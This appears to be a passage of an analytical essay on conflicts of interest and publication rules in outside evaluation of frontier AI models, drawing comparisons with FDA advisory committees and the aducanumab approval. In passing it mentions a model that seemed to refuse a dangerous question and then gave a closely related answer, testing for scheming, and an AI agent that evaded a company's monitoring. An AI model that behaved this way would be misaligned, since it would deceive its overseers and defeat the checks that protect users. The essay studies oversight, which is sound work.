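Zhang and colleagues found no association between committee members' conflicts and how often the FDA departed from the committee's advice. This is consistent with financial ties affecting votes, because a tie affects only one member's vote, and one vote rarely decides the outcome. If two of a committee's 13 members have ties that raise each one's chance of voting yes from 65% to 73%, the ties add about a sixth of a yes vote on average, which matters only if the committee is almost evenly split.

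Even ties strong enough to change a committee's majority could leave its rate of disagreement with the FDA unchanged. If they turn ten recommendations from no to yes, and the FDA was always going to approve five of those drugs and reject the other five, they remove five disagreements and create five new ones. If the FDA instead follows all ten recommendations, a researcher will record ten agreements, even though the agency acted on biased advice.

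Zhang and colleagues' result is more relevant to how FDA officials treat advice from conflicted committees. If officials discounted such advice heavily, they would probably depart from it more often, though the study could have missed a moderate discount.

### What AI evaluators accept from developers

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions about the field's independence have arisen as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. AI evaluators have mostly written their own conflict-of-interest rules, whereas the FDA's advisers must follow rules that the government wrote. The European Commission, however, is consulting experts on how independent and qualified evaluators must be under its code of practice.

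| Source of the rules | Money from developers | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a fair market rate | No other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest stand aside |
| SecureBio | Asks some companies to cover its costs and declines money in other cases | Discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report |
| METR | Accepts none, but uses free tokens | No donations from employees of frontier companies. Discloses conflicts it can't remove |
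| AI Evaluator Forum | Allows payment | No ownership or governance by developers, and no other significant business with them |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends payment by arguing that evaluation should become a proper industry in which evaluators are paid fairly. Neither Apollo Research nor SecureBio will accept a fee that depends on the outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum would forbid such fees for all embedded evaluators.

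This rule removes the crudest incentive, but a developer that pays a fixed fee whatever the evaluator finds can still hire someone else next time. The forum therefore also wants funding arrangements that assure evaluators of continued support after an unflattering report. No evaluator can provide that assurance through its own policy, because the money has to come from someone else.

METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on repeat contracts, but it still has material ties to AI companies. They give it "significant free tokens" to use their models, which it spends on its own research and engineering as well as on evaluations. It also recruits from the same small group of people as the developers, and Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has to compete with them for talent. Some of its staff may therefore expect to work one day for a company they have assessed.

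METR has also been unusually open about how its need for access affects its work. For its study of agents inside four AI companies, it let each company withdraw without disclosure at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced that offer and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. None of these companies had paid METR, so a rule about fees would not have addressed any of these pressures.

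It can be hard to decide whether a grant counts as a developer's money, as SecureBio's funding shows. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's outbreak-detection division, while another division evaluates OpenAI's models. The two divisions have separate leadership and budgets. The foundation is legally separate from OpenAI, but it owns about a quarter of the company and has an almost identical board. The forum's ban on "other significant commercial business" may not cover a charitable grant. Apollo's stricter rule against other grants would cover one from OpenAI itself, and arguably one from a foundation so closely tied to it.

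### Evaluators with something else to sell

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It is also building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents, according to its *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Frontier model developers run many coding agents, so they would be natural customers.

This kind of arrangement has caused problems in accounting. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

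The conflict could be more complicated in AI. If Apollo sold Watcher to a developer whose models it also evaluated, it would have a reason to keep the customer happy, but also a reason to find the developer's existing monitoring inadequate, since that finding would help sell the tool. These incentives wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could judge the model generously and its monitoring harshly, and both judgments would help sales.

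A complete ban on selling products would also have drawbacks. People who have spent years trying to catch models that scheme are probably well placed to build a tool that catches them, and the income could pay for more research. The forum's condition is a reasonable compromise because it rules out other significant business only with frontier AI companies. Apollo could still sell Watcher to any other company that uses coding agents. But it would have to give up frontier developers as major customers, including those it doesn't evaluate, and they might be some of the biggest buyers.

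### Remedies when experts are scarce

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and doesn't reduce the supply of evaluators, but readers rarely know how much to discount the advice. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Advisers who earned more for high guesses inflated their advice further when they had to disclose this, and the guessers didn't discount it enough. AI evaluators have expert readers and reputations to protect, so they may respond better to disclosure, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

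Recusal, in which a person with a conflict stands aside, works well when someone else can do the job. Apollo can replace a tester who owns shares in the developer, but recusal doesn't help if the whole organisation needs that developer's business. Excluding conflicted experts can also make the advice worse. Suppose a conflict leads the good evaluator from the earlier example to withhold half its warnings, so that it catches 30% of unacceptable models instead of 60%. An independent team with less experience might catch only 20%.

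A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining a developer soon after assessing it. American auditors have a narrow version of this rule, under which a firm generally can't audit a company for a year if a member of the audit team becomes that company's chief executive or chief financial officer. A broad ban would make it harder for AI evaluators to recruit, because AI companies are the obvious next employers for their staff. Barring only the lead tester from joining the developer they had just assessed, for one year, would do less harm, especially if someone paid their salary during that time.

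Rotating evaluators limits how close they can become to a developer. The lead partner on an American audit has to change every five years, which is longer than most AI evaluators have been testing frontier models. Replacing the whole organisation would waste what it has learned. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research in May 2026, it drew on private information from an earlier review that a new evaluator would not have had. Rotating the people who lead the work and keeping the organisation makes more sense, at least until there are several good evaluators for each risk.

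With pooled funding, a particular contract would no longer be tied to a particular finding. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. Of the remedies considered here, this is the most likely to increase the supply of experts, since it would give small organisations steadier income than philanthropy does. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so if it controlled the fund, evaluators would need to please the companies as a group instead of a single company. An independent board could decide how to spend the money, or a government could raise it through a compulsory levy.

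A publicly funded evaluator like the UK AI Security Institute also doesn't need a developer's money, but the government that pays for it may want AI companies to invest in Britain. Neither kind of funding would have made much difference to METR's study of internal agents, because the scarce resource there was access.

Assignment by a third party addresses access more directly, because the developer no longer chooses its evaluator. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In a 2013 experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, some plants got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and the researchers had some of the readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their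 pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment.

Gujarat had many auditors to choose from, but if only two or three organisations can test a model for scheming, a lottery will hardly change who gets the work. Assignment would still be valuable because a developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by leaving it out next time. Someone would need the legal authority to make the developer accept the assigned evaluator, which voluntary arrangements don't provide.

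### The developer's own conflict

An evaluator might lose a contract by giving unwelcome advice, but a developer has a larger conflict of interest than any of its evaluators. The developer earns money from a model only by deploying it, and its managers and many of its safety staff own shares that may rise or fall with the launch. It might also lose its lead over a competitor if it follows the unwelcome advice.

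In drug approval, the decider has less at stake. The FDA generally forbids its senior officials to own shares in drug companies. Manufacturers pay for much of its review work through fees, but they owe the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. The agency therefore doesn't profit directly from approving a drug, though it still has conflicts of interest because its officials may hope for jobs in industry later.

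A developer that receives a warning may point out that the evaluator's donors are worried about AI and conclude that it should rely on its own judgment. The donors may be worried, and in the earlier example a warning from the very cautious evaluator raised a 5% risk only to 9.5%, just under the 10% threshold.

But the 5% came from the developer, whose staff benefit if the estimate is low. If a disinterested person given the same tests would have started at 10%, the same warning would raise the risk to 18%, and the developer should hold the model. Correcting for the evaluator's bias but not the developer's would then lead to the wrong decision. A developer that dismisses conflicted advice entirely is left with only its own estimate, even though it has the most to gain.

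The remedies for evaluators' conflicts of interest mostly don't work for developers. Everyone already knows that a company profits from its own product, so disclosing it adds nothing, and the company can't recuse itself from its own release decision. It could assign the risk estimate to staff whose pay and shares don't depend on the launch, but such people may be hard to find in a company that pays nearly everyone partly in stock. Giving the decision to a regulator would remove this conflict, but the regulator would have its own interests and make its own mistakes.

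### Advice against the evaluator's own interest

Suppose a small nonprofit does most of its research on one developer's unreleased models. Nobody has threatened it, but its staff believe the developer will stop inviting them if they cause trouble. They advise against a release anyway. People often give such advice extra weight because they assume nobody would take that risk without good evidence.

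Whether that is right depends on which warnings the evaluator withholds. Without pressure, it would warn about 60% of unacceptable models and 6% of acceptable ones. Suppose under pressure it reports only its best-supported concerns, and so warns about 30% of unacceptable models and 1% of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of a warning then rises from 10 to 30, and a warning should raise the developer's estimate that the model is unacceptable from 5% to 61%. A warning from an evaluator under no pressure should raise it to 34%.

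If the pressure suppresses real and false warnings equally, the ratio stays at 10 and the advice deserves no extra weight. It could deserve less, because the most serious problems tend to be the most expensive to fix and an evaluator might be most afraid to report them. If it withheld three quarters of its real warnings and half of its false ones, the ratio would fall to 5 and the risk after a warning would be 21%, still twice the threshold for holding the model back.

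METR's account of its own choices supports the first version, because the unflattering claims it left out were ones it couldn't solidly defend. On that evidence, when an evaluator that relies on a developer for access does make a criticism, it is probably better founded than average. However, this is one organisation's description of itself, and it concerns details in a report, where the stakes were lower than in a release decision.

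An evaluator's interests are also easy to misjudge. Criticising a famous company can attract donors and press coverage or help sell a monitoring tool, and an evaluator that has already lost its access risks little by doing so. Advice deserves extra credit only when giving it harms the evaluator's interests on balance.

The real cases so far are mild. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, yet METR criticised the reasoning in several places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went further and rejected the company's argument. But METR accepted both conclusions, which must have made the criticism easier for Anthropic to take. In April 2026, SecureBio published its concerns about GPT-5.5, reporting that the model sometimes seemed to refuse a dangerous question and then gave a closely related answer. The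 OpenAI Foundation had not yet decided on the $17.2 million grant, which still went ahead.

Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 was the most direct challenge, and it didn't end Apollo's relationship with Anthropic either. Anthropic gave Apollo a snapshot of Opus 4.6 the following year, and OpenAI has since let six Apollo employees work inside the company. Evaluators may therefore overestimate the penalty for giving bad news. If the penalty is small, advice against release deserves less extra weight, and evaluators have less excuse for keeping quiet.

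Pressure on evaluators also hurts the developer. In the version where the nonprofit reports only its best-supported concerns, the absence of a warning lowers the risk from 5% to only 3.6%, compared with about 2% for an evaluator under no pressure. A developer that wants its clean reports to be reassuring therefore has good reason to guarantee in writing, before the first results come in, that the evaluator will have access to its next few models.

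## Publishing findings and disagreement

A promise of future access makes an evaluator's clean reports more reassuring to the developer, but people outside the company benefit only if they can read the reports. An evaluator and a developer can publish the fact that a review took place, its findings, its recommendation, or any disagreement between evaluators or between an evaluator and the developer. They often publish only some of these, and readers can infer different things from each.

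### What outsiders can infer

Suppose a developer announces that an outside team has tested its new model but never publishes the results. The evaluator is the good one from the earlier example, which warns about 60% of unacceptable models and 6% of acceptable ones. The developer suppresses every warning, but also leaves 40% of clean reports unpublished for mundane reasons such as lack of staff time. Out of 1,000 models tested this way, 452 would have no published results, and 38 of those would be unacceptable. An outsider should therefore raise the estimated risk from 5% to about 8%.

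If the developer always published its clean reports, missing results would be as alarming as a warning, and the risk would be 34%. But an outsider who didn't know about the review couldn't infer anything from the missing results. A developer that expects bad news therefore has a reason to keep the review itself secret. A public list of reviews would be valuable for this reason, even without any results.

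Published findings let readers apply their own standard of acceptable risk. How far to trust those findings depends partly on who could have stopped their publication, because a reassuring finding is better evidence if the evaluator could have published a worrying one without permission. A Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025) offered several possible publication arrangements, ranging from evaluators publishing after the release without the company's approval to the company publishing a report it had reviewed and possibly redacted.

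A recommendation without findings is harder to use because readers can't tell whether the evaluator considers the model unusually dangerous or is itself just unusually cautious. They could still learn from the recommendation if they knew how often the evaluator had been right before, but no AI evaluator has such a record.

Published disagreement can reveal how confident a developer really is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's risk report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor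 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but obscured how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Readers learned this only because METR could publish its objection. Still, a disagreement doesn't show who is right. Published agreement also means little unless the evaluator was free to disagree in public.

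### What the FDA publishes

The FDA's advisory committees come close to publishing everything. A 1972 law on federal advisory committees requires the agency to announce meetings in advance, hold them in public except when they cover matters such as trade secrets, and keep detailed minutes. The FDA posts the briefing papers at least two business days before a meeting and later publishes a transcript. Readers can compare the company's account of a trial with the FDA staff's, see how each member voted, and find out what worried the minority.

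The papers sometimes show disputes inside the agency too. Before the committee met on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the FDA published a favourable clinical review and a long dissent by one of its statisticians, so the committee and the public could see before the vote that the staff were divided.

The FDA also publishes many of its own reasons. When it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it has to release its reviews within 30 days, including any disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. For decades it was much more secretive about refusals. It explained them to the company in a "complete response letter", and the company decided how much to tell investors and patients.

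In a 2015 study, FDA staff led by Peter Lurie compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and the releases they did issue omitted most of the FDA's objections. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one company mentioned this in its press release.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 refusal letters, mostly for drugs that it later approved. That September it released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It still redacts trade secrets. A refusal letter explains the application's problems and need not mention the advisory committee. Readers may therefore know the advisers' reasons and the agency's reasons without knowing what officials thought of the advice.

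The European Medicines Agency has published its assessments of refused drugs for years. When members of its drug committee disagree with the majority, the agency attaches their signed reasons to the assessment. AI evaluators could easily do the same, since a dissenting tester could write a page in an afternoon.

### Should advisers vote?

George Tidmarsh wanted FDA committees to stop voting on individual drugs because he thought their time was better spent on general questions. Votes may also be a poor way to report what experts think. A vote reduces a day of argument to two numbers, which depend on how the agency worded the question. Investors and journalists then tend to focus on the numbers and ignore the argument, so a 7–6 vote and a 6–7 vote produce opposite headlines even though they reflect nearly the same opinion.

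Daval and Kesselheim disagree and want a standard yes-or-no question at such meetings. The best argument for their position is that without a vote, the agency usually summarises the discussion. Officials who wanted to approve a drug that ten of 11 members opposed could then truthfully report that "members expressed a range of views", which they couldn't do after a recorded vote of 10–1.

Greenberg and colleagues found that members of the FDA's cancer committee seldom struggled to choose between yes and no, which also favours voting. Members had more difficulty with questions about withdrawing an approved use, so the agency might ask for written estimates as well as votes there. Keeping the vote and publishing each member's reasons seems better than doing only one.

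AI evaluators rarely vote in public, but when their own staff disagree, they still have to choose how much of the disagreement to publish. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment of Anthropic judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. "Most" could mean six people out of ten or nine out of ten. METR could easily have given a count, which would have shown readers how contested the judgment was.

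### The pledges and agreements of autumn 2026

Until recently, AI developers controlled nearly everything that evaluators published about unreleased models. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Contract excerpts it released defined "confidential information" to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by those terms would have needed permission to disclose the restrictions on what it could publish.

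In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. In the passage of his essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September.

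Both pledges were mainly about access. Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which also set out conditions for publication. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to speak directly to the company's board. Under their terms, companies could redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. The letter is a useful standard for judging the agreements that followed.

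| Arrangement | Who controls the text | What the developer may redact | Whether the evaluator may say that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | The evaluator writes and OpenAI approves | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Amodei's and Altman's pledges, September 2026 | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements |
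| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | METR | Sensitive or non-public information | Yes, and whether a finding depended on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Apollo | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

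Under an agreement with METR, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in each. METR described the terms of its November assessment more broadly, writing that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". METR's account is first-hand, and it implies that the categories restrict Anthropic very little. The right to report redactions is therefore readers' main protection.

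METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Readers of the assessment know roughly how much they are missing, which they would not have known under OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce only let the company "request" redactions, but this may not be weaker than Anthropic's power to require them. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so nobody independent of OpenAI and its foundation settles the dispute.

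Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, because risks from internal use are one of the main reasons for working inside a company. The board committee will get the complete findings, and Transluce will tell the public what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI turned down.

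Apollo has an unusual rule about conversations with OpenAI staff. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company keep an accurate remark out of the report if Apollo can't confirm it another way. Apollo calls its rights to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the pilot.

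The publication terms for OpenAI's other two partners are less clear. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include disclosure periods before publication, which typically give a company time to fix a weakness before outsiders read about it.

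### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics have mostly compared OpenAI's agreements with Altman's pledge. One complaint is that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who had also complained about the lack of access to internal messages, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

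OpenAI disputes that it is a closed company. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But he points out that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which makes him suspect it is retreating from it. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

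The critics are right about access, since Transluce itself describes its access as not "employee-like". OpenAI has become much more permissive about publication in the space of a year. Its partners can now criticise the conditions they work under, and two have already published those conditions in detail.

### Evidence before certification

Cotra thinks much of the debate about verifying and auditing developers has the wrong starting point, because an auditor first needs a precise claim to check. She argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An outsider who certified claims this vague would mostly be adding their reputation to a private opinion.

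She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own views on the difficult judgments. In the long term, she wants shared technical standards that governments could enforce across the industry. She doesn't see how anyone could write them without a common understanding of the current risks and of which precautions work.

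Publication would also help companies learn from one another. Lawyers and rivalry make it hard for competitors to share detailed safety methods privately, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going faster than company employees do, could also take part. Readers could judge the evaluators too, which is hard when an evaluator publishes only a verdict, because a thorough investigation then looks much like a lenient one.

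Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions, and acknowledges that METR didn't publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation. She still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

Apollo Research favours assessments that try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This looks like the approach Cotra criticises, but Apollo and Cotra may disagree less in practice. In its OpenAI pilot, Apollo will examine claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion", which is specific enough to suggest experiments. If Apollo publishes the results of those experiments, it will produce the kind of evidence Cotra wants, but if OpenAI redacts most of them, readers will get only a verdict.

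### When the evidence has to stay secret

Anthropic argues that expert verdicts are the best available substitute when it can't publish the evidence. It wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who then publish their reasoned conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

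This argument is strong when publication would be dangerous. Nobody should publish a working recipe for a biological weapon to prove that a model can produce one. People already rely on experts in similar cases. Weapons inspectors, for example, report whether a country has complied with a treaty without publishing the designs they saw.

The case for withholding material is weaker when the secret is commercial. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment because the material could help other developers move faster. That is a safety concern as well as a business one, because rivals that learned how Anthropic had sped up its research might speed up their own. But outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have had that effect.

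Cotra's approach therefore probably works better for some subjects than for others. An account of how an AI agent evaded a company's monitoring can help every developer improve its defences, once the company has fixed the flaw. But evidence about how fast AI is improving AI is hard to separate from advice on how to use AI for that purpose.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by judging the redactions as well as the risk. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's first sabotage report. After reading the full and redacted versions, it concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. Readers still had to trust METR, but on a narrower question than whether the model was safe.

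Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. American bank examiners keep their ratings confidential, so the comparison supports keeping evaluators' findings confidential too. But regulators can order a bank to change, and METR can't order Anthropic to. Gyges argues that METR isn't a meaningful check on Anthropic because the company could revoke whatever authority METR has, and because METR has too few staff and too little independence. An evaluator in that position depends on publicity more than a regulator does, since it has few other ways to make a developer act.

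### The costs of disclosure

Secrets can also leak from outside reviewers. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and shares the most sensitive material with only a few of its own staff. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

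Neither incident involved a published report, so they support giving evaluators better security, or having them work on the developer's own machines, rather than keeping findings secret. Publication adds a different risk, because a detailed account of a flaw helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. Delaying publication by a few weeks or months deals with most such cases. Delay could also help with trade secrets, since training methods lose commercial value as competitors develop their own. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts already included one clause that ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

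Publication may also make evaluators less frank. A tester who would tell a safety team "this monitor is useless" may write "we identified opportunities for improvement" if journalists are going to read it. An evaluator could give the developer a blunt private report and the public a more careful one, but the two versions can end up differing in substance, as Anthropic's own did over the factor of two. The evaluator could limit this by stating the same conclusions in both and leaving only sensitive details out of the public one.

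The most important drawback of compulsory publication may be that developers refuse reviews altogether. Suppose developers act on half of the warnings they receive privately, and would act on 80% if they knew the warnings would become public. Compulsory publication would then lead to more action overall unless more than 37.5% of developers refused reviews because of it. The break-even point would be lower if, as seems likely, the refusals came mainly from developers with the riskiest models. The risk of refusal is a good reason for evaluators to accept some redactions while reviews are voluntary, but not where the law requires a review, because the developer can't refuse.

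### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

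OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust their work required. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several policy violations, but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

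The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

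Wang's case seems to have been about something else. She wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't completed her request to remove it. All three denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers can describe only what the company told them. The accounts may be partly compatible, since Korbak could have broken a rule about confidential material while doing his job in good faith, especially if the rules on what he could tell METR were unclear.

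The letter expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI continued that work, agreeing to new METR assessments in November, but its new rules limit which employees Apollo can speak to freely and what Apollo can publish from those conversations. Clear rules could protect employees who follow them by showing in advance what they may share. They would offer more protection if OpenAI also promised in writing not to punish anyone for answering an approved evaluator's questions honestly.

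## Accountability when advice is overruled

Clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator help candid advice reach a developer, but someone still has to answer for the decision if the developer rejects that advice. Accountability requires a named decision-maker, a duty to give reasons, someone able to question those reasons, and consequences if they are inadequate. A company that says only that it "considered all external feedback" doesn't identify who made the decision or explain why. A chief executive who explains the decision in a detailed memo is still not very accountable if no outsider may question it.

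### Why the outcome doesn't settle it

A developer is sometimes right to overrule an evaluator. In the earlier example, about two in three of the good evaluator's warnings were false alarms. A developer that recognizes a false alarm and releases the model has made a good decision.

For the same reason, a good outcome is weak evidence that the developer decided well. If a developer launches without reading the warning, the model will still be acceptable about two times in three. Another developer might investigate carefully, reduce the risk to 5%, launch, and still get a bad outcome. Judging the two by their results would often mean praising the careless developer and blaming the careful one.

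Results become more informative as they accumulate. Suppose a developer overrules 20 warnings, each time estimating a 10% chance that the model will prove unacceptable. If its estimates are right, five or more of the 20 models will prove unacceptable only about 4% of the time, so five failures would be fairly good evidence that the developer is too optimistic. No AI developer has a record nearly that long, and nobody should want to learn about catastrophic risks by letting failures accumulate. Reviewers therefore have to judge a decision by what the decider knew at the time, which requires a written record.

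### How the FDA came to approve aducanumab

The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm) is an unusually well-documented case of a regulator going against its advisers. The staff of two House committees, on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents for *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

Biogen, the manufacturer, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The company then analysed a fuller set of data and found that one trial had succeeded and the other had failed. In the successful trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. FDA and Biogen staff spent the next year analysing the data together, in at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges.

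On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee to vote on four questions. One member thought the successful trial by itself was strong evidence that the drug worked, eight disagreed and two were uncertain. No member thought a small earlier trial supported the drug's effectiveness. Five saw strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease, and six were uncertain. Finally, ten members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain.

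At that point the FDA was considering ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. In April 2021 a council of the agency's own experts also gave the application unfavourable feedback. Within three weeks the FDA had switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves a "surrogate endpoint", a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA used amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, as that measure. The previous November, Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the advisers that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

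The FDA did not put the new question to the committee or to its own internal council. At the final briefing, the director of the FDA's biostatistics office objected that there was too little evidence for any kind of approval. Other senior officials supported the new route, and the FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

### The FDA's reasons and its critics

In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, written to the committee's chair that day, Dunn (2021) argued that the committee had voted no largely because the two trials conflicted, and that accelerated approval exists for drugs whose benefit is still uncertain. Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the drug centre, explained publicly in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the drug had clearly reduced plaque in every study that measured it, and that the agency could remove it from the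 market if a required follow-up trial failed. Officials had also talked to patients and carers who were willing to accept uncertainty about the benefit, according to BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer's approval* (2021).

Some specialists agreed. Ron Petersen of the Mayo Clinic told Alzforum that approving aducanumab now and requiring proof of benefit soon was "the best path forward" (*Aducanumab Approved to Treat Alzheimer's Disease*).

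The critics had strong arguments too. In its own 2018 guidance, the FDA had found no sufficiently reliable evidence that reducing amyloid would predict a benefit. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds on brain scans, though most had no symptoms. The trials had enrolled only people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, but the first label covered everyone with the disease until the FDA narrowed it a month later. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

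The FDA had never asked its advisers to vote on accelerated approval, so it could truthfully reply that they had never voted against it. It told the House committees that it had relied partly on results for two similar drugs, including some that came out after the November meeting. The newer results were a good reason both to reconsider the application and to reconvene the committee.

AI developers could easily do something similar. If an evaluator advises against a public release, the company could release the model to a million users as a "limited preview" and say that the advice was about a different release. Anyone who changes a plan in response to an objection should ask the same advisers about the new plan.

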